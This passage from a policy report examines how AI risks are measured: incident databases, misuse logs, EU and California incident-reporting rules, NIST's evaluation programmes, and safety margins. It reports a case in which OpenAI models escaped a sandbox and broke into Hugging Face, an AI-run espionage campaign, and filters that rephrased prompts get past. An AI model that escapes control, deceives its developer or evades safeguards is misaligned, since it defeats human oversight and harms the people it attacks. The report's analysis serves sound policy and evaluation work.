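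She also takes the recent surge in incidents as a sign that prevention may be falling short, but these counts lack the same denominator. The AIID added 279 incidents between January 2025 and the publication of her brief in October, bringing the total to more than 1,200. Prevention may well be inadequate, but the number of users and journalists' interest in AI also grew quickly in those years.

### Developers' reports of misuse

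Developers can look for misuse in their own logs. Hoffmann describes reports by Microsoft and OpenAI that hackers linked to North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT for phishing and other deception. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discusses an espionage campaign that people directed but in which Claude carried out most of the operations autonomously. This campaign is stronger evidence of real use than a score on a simulated network, but one case does not show how common such campaigns are.

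Unlike outsiders, a developer knows how many conversations its models have had, so it could publish a rate of misuse, but it would first need to count the misuse accurately. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the rest. Out of 10 million conversations, it would flag 90 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

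Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but they may not be able to tell why someone asked a question. Rao and colleagues report that Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations, can't definitively determine a user's intentions. A rise in account bans may reflect a better filter or more reviewers rather than more misuse. Developers choose which cases to publish, and they have no logs for open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

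### What the records reveal about each risk

| Risk | Incident databases | Developers' misuse reports |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | An attack that becomes public, but seldom a failed or secret attempt | Suspicious requests, but not what the person did afterwards |
| Information security | Known breaches and researchers' demonstrations | Campaigns that the developer detected on its own models |
| Harmful bias | Cases that a lawsuit or journalist exposed | Little, since most bias involves no misuse |
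| Environmental impact | Very little, since the harm is seldom a single event | Nothing |

There may be no cases of severe CBRN misuse to count, and the absence of cases is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If AI-assisted attacks occurred at random once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in four years would be 67 per cent (e⁻⁰·⁴). Even at an average of three attacks every four years, that chance would be 5 per cent. Developers' logs may contain earlier warning signs, but with the same uncertainty about users' intentions.

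Security records contain more cases, but victims may not notice a break-in or know that the attacker used AI. Hoffmann also found that most attacks on AI systems recorded in the AIID were experiments that caused no real harm, so they do not show how often criminals exploit weaknesses in these systems.

Many biased decisions may go unrecognised. A person rejected for a job by an algorithm, for example, seldom sees how it treated other applicants. The news organisation ProPublica examined scores for more than 18,000 people from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. It found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, a pattern that no defendant could have seen from a single score. Audits that use matched job applications can also find bias without waiting for a complaint.

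A fault may stay hidden even when people complain. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut home care hours for many disabled people whose needs had not changed. Neither the agency nor the supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The errors affected more than 19 per cent of the people in the programme.

Incident records are of least use for environmental impact. Hoffmann excludes energy consumption because it rarely causes a separate, identifiable incident.

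### Reporting duties since 2024

When NIST published the Profile in July 2024, it wrote that "Formal channels do not currently exist to report and document AI incidents". The EU and California now have such channels, but these cover only some developers and some kinds of harm.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. The Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce this duty from August 2026. Serious incidents include deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights (including some cases of discrimination), and serious harm to property or the environment. Under the Code of Practice, deadlines for a first report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property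 or the environment.

The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, which would do more to reveal bias in decisions. However, in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, with those for recruitment applying by December 2027 at the latest. Even once the duty applies, companies can report only the discrimination they notice.

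California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also submit reports.

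The statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets a high threshold for a critical safety incident. Most kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape control also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The definition does not cover biased decisions or the ordinary use of electricity and water.

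California's first AI safety law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. A state official told a hearing in August 2026 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators instead.

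New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that include incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws covered the break-in. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the answer "far from clear", while AEI's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* concludes that none of them required a report. The official's statement supports AEI's view for California but does not settle the question for New York or Illinois.

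*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in. The governor's office recommends expanding incident reporting in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026). The state would have to take further action to do this, and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) expects any binding safety requirement to meet federal opposition.

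A lower threshold would produce more reports but might make the serious ones harder to find among minor faults. The state could avoid this by requiring prompt reports of serious incidents and near misses, and periodic counts of the rest. The break-in was serious but had no reported deaths or injuries, so a threshold based mainly on casualties was bound to miss it.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that one purpose of SB 53 is to generate evidence for later policy. But SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so outsiders can't count or examine them. Some secrecy is justified because a report may describe a weakness the developer has not yet fixed. The Office of Emergency Services must send its own report to the legislature and the governor, omitting trade secrets and security-sensitive details, according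 to the copy of the statute published by Counsel Stack. These annual reports are due to begin in 2027 and will contain anonymised totals.

A total will show how many incidents met the law's definition and were reported to the state, but readers will also need the number of uses to calculate a rate. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a set of slides on NIST's website, proposes creating a database of AI systems before any incident occurs. The database would count systems, which is a poor substitute for counting uses because one chatbot may have a million times as many users as another.

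## The measurement research proposed, and what to do until it is done

Several organisations have listed the research that AI evaluation still needs, but mostly as broad questions, such as how well pre-release tests predict what happens after release. Before anyone can use the answers in guidance, researchers have to turn each question into a study that uses data they can collect and defines what result would justify recommending a particular test.

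### Turning open questions into studies

*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, groups CAISI's questions into the validity of measurements, the interpretation of results, and measurement in real use. The international network published its own list in February 2026. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should state a test's purpose in advance, but not on whether every test needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. They also had no settled method for testing a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

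Neither list contains study designs. The table shows what some could look like.

| Open question | Possible study | Data needed | Result that would justify naming a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do tests before release predict what happens in use? | Compare an email agent's scores on a hijacking test with how often harmless planted attacks succeed in the accounts of users who have agreed to take part | Both success rates for about 50 versions of the agent | A test score that reliably goes with a low success rate in use |
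| What is the right baseline for an AI tool? | Give the same matched job applications to recruiters, to an AI tool, and to recruiters who use the tool | Several thousand pairs of applications for each group | A stable estimate of the gap that recruiters produce without AI |
| When can one AI model grade another? | Have experts and automated judges score the same answers | Expert labels for a random sample, including answers the judge passed as safe | A judge with known rates of missed harm and false alarms |
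| Do safeguards reduce harm? | Switch on a new safeguard for randomly chosen accounts first | Confirmed misuse and total conversations in each group | A quick test of the safeguard that predicts the reduction in misuse |

The study of the email agent needs many versions of the agent because a small sample would give too imprecise an estimate of the correlation between the two success rates. If researchers tested ten versions and found a correlation of 0.7, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.92, so the test could be anywhere from nearly useless to very good. With 50 versions and the same correlation, it would run from 0.52 to 0.82. Few companies have 50 comparable versions of one product, so competitors would have to pool their results, perhaps through NIST.

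The recruitment study would need about 4,500 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 1 percentage point. This assumes that answers for the two names differ in about 6 per cent of pairs, as GPT-3.5's did in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. A model could assess that many pairs in hours, but recruiters would need weeks.

Only a large developer could run the study of safeguards. If one conversation in 100,000 involves misuse and a safeguard prevents a fifth of it, the expected counts with a million conversations in each group are 10 and 8, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. With 50 million in each group, they are 500 and 400, and the difference is more than three times its standard error of 30. The developer would also have to justify leaving some accounts without the safeguard. It could justify this for an unproven phishing filter, but hardly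 for a filter against weapons misuse.

For weapons misuse, Keller, Steed and Bergman ask for reproducible ways to measure whether AI helps people with laboratory work, the subject of NIST's draft on uplift. Neither list mentions environmental impact. The most useful study on that subject would test accounting rules. Researchers could give five teams the same meter readings and draft rules, and check whether their totals agreed to within, say, 10 per cent. If the totals agreed, a standards body could adopt the rules without waiting for better meters.

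Evaluators can't run every study. The French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security recommends that they first decide which results would change what they do next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If a company would release a model whether it scored 10 or 90 per cent on a test, the test doesn't help with that decision. The institute also recommends starting with light tests and looking more closely only if they detect something.

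Much of the remaining work is not scientific. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts problems by type and suggests who could work on each. Of the 30 problems it lists in the stages from planning to evaluating a risk, six reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus, 14 arise because AI fits poorly with established methods of managing risk, and ten are failures to apply what people already agree on. For example, developers apply their thresholds so differently that outsiders can't compare them, a problem that regulators and standards bodies could help to solve. The classification is a matter of judgement, the list is not exhaustive, and some of the 14 may also need research. But the paper gives further reason to doubt that immature science is the main cause of the gaps.

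### Lessons from medicine, cars and aircraft

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), Weidinger of Google DeepMind, Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and their co-authors draw three lessons from how other industries learned to test their products: measure what happens in real use, keep refining the measures, and build lasting institutions to do the work.

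Their main example of the first lesson comes from vaccines. Officials learned from a US reporting system for side effects that some people developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Reports of medical devices that failed for patients of some races likewise informed guidelines on whom to include in trials. By contrast, fewer than 6 per cent of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system.

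Health officials could turn the vaccine system's reports into rates because they knew roughly how many doses each age group had received. AI incident databases lack an equivalent count.

Car safety illustrates the second lesson. Officials first blamed drivers for accidents and responded with driving licences and laws against drink-driving. When deaths kept rising, they began to ask how well a car protects the people inside it. European regulators later broadened this to include pedestrians and cyclists. AI developers might likewise begin by testing whether code written by a model works. If they then found that users often misunderstood working code, they could add a test of how easy it is to read.

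The third lesson is partly about money. In 2022, running HELM, a public set of benchmarks, once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and used 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. A national agency can pay for such work year after year. Weidinger and colleagues cite an estimate that vehicle safety measures saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. The estimate depends on a baseline of how many people would have died without those measures.

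They also credit the US Food and Drug Administration with Harvey Wiley's "Poison Squad", volunteers who ate food additives so that scientists could record the effects, but Wiley began these experiments at the Department of Agriculture in 1902, before Congress passed the first general food and drug law in 1906. This history is more relevant to NIST, which has no power to regulate AI companies either, because a government laboratory measured the harm first and regulation followed.

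These industries had far more accidents to learn from. More than 50,000 people died on US roads in 1966. If chance variation is roughly the square root of the number of deaths, it would be about 220 a year, so a measure that prevented a tenth of the deaths, or about 5,000, would be detectable within a year. No such count exists for AI-assisted weapons attacks. The industries' products also changed more slowly. A patient takes the same molecule that researchers tested, and a car model stays on sale for years, whereas Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 in about two months.

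Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge other differences. Developers design generative AI for open-ended use, the same input can produce different outputs, and harm may develop over a long relationship with a chatbot. They conclude that these difficulties make a science of evaluation more necessary. That is a good reason to do the research, but it may not succeed as quickly as it did for seat belts.

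Aircraft engineers calculate the risk of very rare failures from the aircraft's parts, because measuring it in flight would take too long. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. To show by flying alone that an aircraft meets this limit, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. In a calculation, if two independent systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10 billion, which is within the limit. But if 1 per cent of the first system's failures also disable the second, the chance is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the limit.

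Developers can't yet make this calculation for a chatbot protected by two filters. Both filters may be language models trained on similar text, so a prompt that gets past one may well get past the other. Neither has a known failure rate against someone who keeps rewording a request.

Nuclear power is the closest parallel for weapons misuse because severe accidents are rare. Safety engineers map how smaller failures could combine into a disaster, and they have records of how often pumps and valves fail. Evaluators could map the steps of an attack the same way, but experts would have to guess most of the probabilities. Road safety is a better model for prompt injection and biased decisions, because these failures are common enough for developers to compare test scores with what happens later.

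### What NIST has begun

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) tests models on data that developers have never seen. Outside organisations can submit a model to be tested or a private dataset with a task. NIST runs the models itself and publishes each model's name and score with a measure of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model, according to the road map that NIST (2026) published on 24 July. NIST wants it to grow in four phases to hundreds of tasks, but gives no dates.

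NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, none of which measures any of the four risks. One has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on identifying differences in human genomes. The third has models look for public-safety emergencies in 3,000 images.

The emergency test's scoring could still be useful for safety. NIST uses a detection cost function, which normally multiplies the rate of missed events by how often such events occur and how serious a miss is, does the same for false alarms, and adds the results. A lower score is better. Suppose one request in 1,000 to a chatbot is dangerous. A lenient filter misses 10 per cent of dangerous requests and blocks 5 per cent of harmless ones, while a strict filter misses 2 per cent and blocks 20 per cent. If a miss is 1,000 times as serious as a false alarm,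 the lenient filter is better, scoring 0.15 against 0.22. If a miss is 10,000 times as serious, the strict filter is better, scoring 0.40 against 1.05. An evaluator who uses this score has to state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which NIST left undecided when it asked for systems to "properly handle" dangerous requests.

AITE could test for some of the four risks, given suitable datasets. It would suit measuring error rates by group or the detection of malicious instructions, because a program can check the answers. NIST plans to accept sensitive but unclassified data, which may allow some tests of biological or chemical knowledge but not classified ones. A blind dataset can't measure how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, and the published metrics don't include energy use.

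NIST's other new project is a method for designing tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft, NIST AI 200-2, that was open for comment from 7 August to 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation first states its objectives, then defines what to measure and builds the assessment, carries it out, and interprets the results. As in an athletics competition, the assessment consists of several events, each producing data on a concept of interest.

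To find out whether a note-taking system works equally well for all patients, a hospital could combine a benchmark of accents, a red-teaming exercise and a month of supervised use. NIST (2025) has already tried a similar combination of model tests, red-teaming and field tests in a pilot called ARIA 0.1. It summarised the judgements of experts and ordinary testers in what it calls measurement trees.

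TEVV-Athlon is flexible enough to cover bias, information security and perhaps environmental impact, and an organisation with the right experts could use it for weapons misuse. But Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, points out that the draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. TEVV-Athlon may therefore help an organisation choose an instrument and a baseline, but two organisations that follow it could still produce results that are not comparable.

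A common standard may come from the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with the agency. One of its six task groups is working on a "zero draft" of a testing standard, a preliminary text for standards bodies to develop, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

### Flexible guidance until methods mature

Meanwhile, governments have to decide what to ask of companies whose products are already in use. NIST currently offers voluntary guidance and lets each organisation choose its tests. This policy is more defensible than the Profile's vagueness might suggest, because a named test is hard to withdraw once companies have built their procedures around it, even if it turns out to be a bad one. If NIST had chosen the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, companies would now be reporting scores that barely distinguish one model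 from another.

Marks, a technology risk consultant, writes that an organisation can become very good at showing it completed an assessment without showing it assessed the right risk. He therefore considers flexibility "not a weakness that compliance departments need to correct". In 2025, NIST published an outline for a testing standard and asked readers to identify anything "not ready for standardization", which suggests that it takes the danger of premature rules seriously. Cooperation with developers has also given the government access it might not otherwise have. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with them, some on unreleased models.

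Nobody has said what would count as mature. A company whose test might delay a profitable product has little reason to improve the test, and outsiders can't judge progress if the methods are secret. On 3 August 2026, the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

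NIST could partly answer this objection by setting a review date for each gap and stating what evidence would close it. For prompt injection, for example, it could promise to recommend a test once scores had predicted attacks in real use across 50 versions. This would define "until methods mature", but companies would still have little incentive to supply the data. Waiting is also hard to justify for environmental impact, where the main thing missing is agreement on what to count.

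### Provisional tests and thresholds

If every company uses a different test, researchers can't pool the results to learn which scores predict harm. A government that sets a common test early, even a poor one, starts collecting the data needed to improve that test.

Europe's car emissions rules developed this way. After the Volkswagen scandal showed how badly a laboratory test could mislead, the European Union added a road test in 2017. It first allowed new diesel models to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. From 2020, it allowed new models only 1.43 times the limit, or about 114 milligrams. Regulators used the road test before it was perfect, and manufacturers knew in advance that the limit would tighten.

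Critics of provisional tests can cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. Marks reports that NIST discusses this danger in the TEVV-Athlon draft. A developer could train a model to resist the attacks in an official test and leave it open to others. Provisional rules also tend to last. Employers were still using the four-fifths rule for hiring decades after 1978. Revision may also be too slow. NIST took nine months to write the Profile under a presidential deadline, while Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about five months.

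The design of the rule can address much of this. A test that expires after a year unless the agency renews it can't stay in force through neglect. New private questions make it harder to train models for the test. To keep results comparable, evaluators could run both the old and new versions on the same 20 models before retiring the old one. The agency could also revise the questions every few months but the threshold only once a year, so that companies have time to plan.

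A wrong threshold does more damage for some risks than for others. If a limit on successful prompt injections is too lax, companies will probably notice attacks and can ask for a stricter limit, but a lax threshold for weapons misuse may go unnoticed until an attack. It is therefore safer to use a provisional threshold for weapons misuse to trigger extra safeguards than to certify that a model is harmless.

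### Margins that widen with uncertainty

Regulators can require a larger safety margin when a measurement is less certain, as a bridge engineer uses more steel when unsure of its strength. Suppose at most 5 per cent of attacks on an agent may succeed in a standard test, and the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval must be below that limit. An agent fails if 2 of 100 attacks succeed, because the interval reaches 7 per cent. An agent with the same score passes if it was tested on 1,000 attacks and 20 succeeded, because the interval reaches only 3.1 per cent. This gives companies an incentive to test more thoroughly, which voluntary guidance does not.

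Margins can also allow for progress between tests. Early in 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, which is about 2.4-fold growth in six months. At that rate, a developer that tests twice a year and wants safeguards in place before a model can do ten-hour tasks should act when it can do four-hour ones. Even acting at four hours would have been too late for the newest models, which improved faster than the trend.

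The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues say this margin should cover later gains in capability, abilities that tests miss, and safeguards that people get round. They add that developers' own frameworks often leave such margins out.

But a margin is easy to calculate only when the uncertainty comes from sample size. If a test measures the wrong thing, running it 10,000 times produces a narrow interval around a misleading number. For weapons misuse, the uncertainty may be so wide that no model could pass. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI on its main outcome, but it was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' success rate. The models it tested would therefore have failed if developers had been required to rule out a doubling. If release depended on meeting that requirement, the policy could amount to a ban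 without any legislature having voted for one.

Regulators could avoid that outcome by applying the margin to safeguards instead of to release, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a small group of vetted users, and widen access as evidence accumulates. These measures still burden people with harmless requests, but regulators can measure that burden and reverse the measures if later evidence is reassuring. When a test's validity is doubtful, the size of the margin remains a judgement, and regulators should say so instead of presenting it as a calculation.

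### Requirements on process and disclosure

A government can also set no limits on outcomes and only require companies to test, keep records and publish what they find. It can do this without knowing the right limit. It could require every developer to report the number of attempts in a red-teaming exercise, the baseline in an uplift study, or the total energy its models use. Researchers would then have data for many of the studies they want to run.

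Even voluntary documentation can change what companies measure. Weidinger and colleagues credit Model Cards, a standard form for describing AI models, with spreading the practice of reporting results separately for different groups. Developers who wanted to complete that part of the form had to measure results for each group.

However, a company can follow every step and learn nothing. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that leading AI companies have promised access to outside evaluators, and asks how to ensure that the results are useful. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a model may miss risks that the model's training data or internal workings would reveal. The developer may also choose and pay the evaluator, decide what to examine, and veto the publication of bad results. Ziosi and colleagues cite research that found such arrangements in early audits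 described as external.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by companies or vendors they selected. This is an overstatement, since CAISI and UK AISI also test models, though CAISI does so under voluntary agreements with developers. The federation proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Ziosi and colleagues describe other proposals, such as having a regulator assign evaluators in rotation and giving evaluators a legal right to publish critical findings.

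Such changes would make evaluators more independent but would not improve the tests. Governments can help improve the tests by specifying what a report must contain. Readers can judge a company's testing much better if it has to publish "2 successes in 100 attempts by four testers over three days" than if it only has to confirm that it carried out red-teaming.

Some test content has to stay private. Canada's AI safety institute wants as much transparency as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive weapons or cyber datasets and details of successful attacks, as UK AISI reports. Disclosure therefore works best for environmental impact, because outsiders can calculate totals from published figures. For weapons misuse, the public would see the counts and the method but not the questions, and someone with access to the questions would still have to decide whether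 the score indicates danger.
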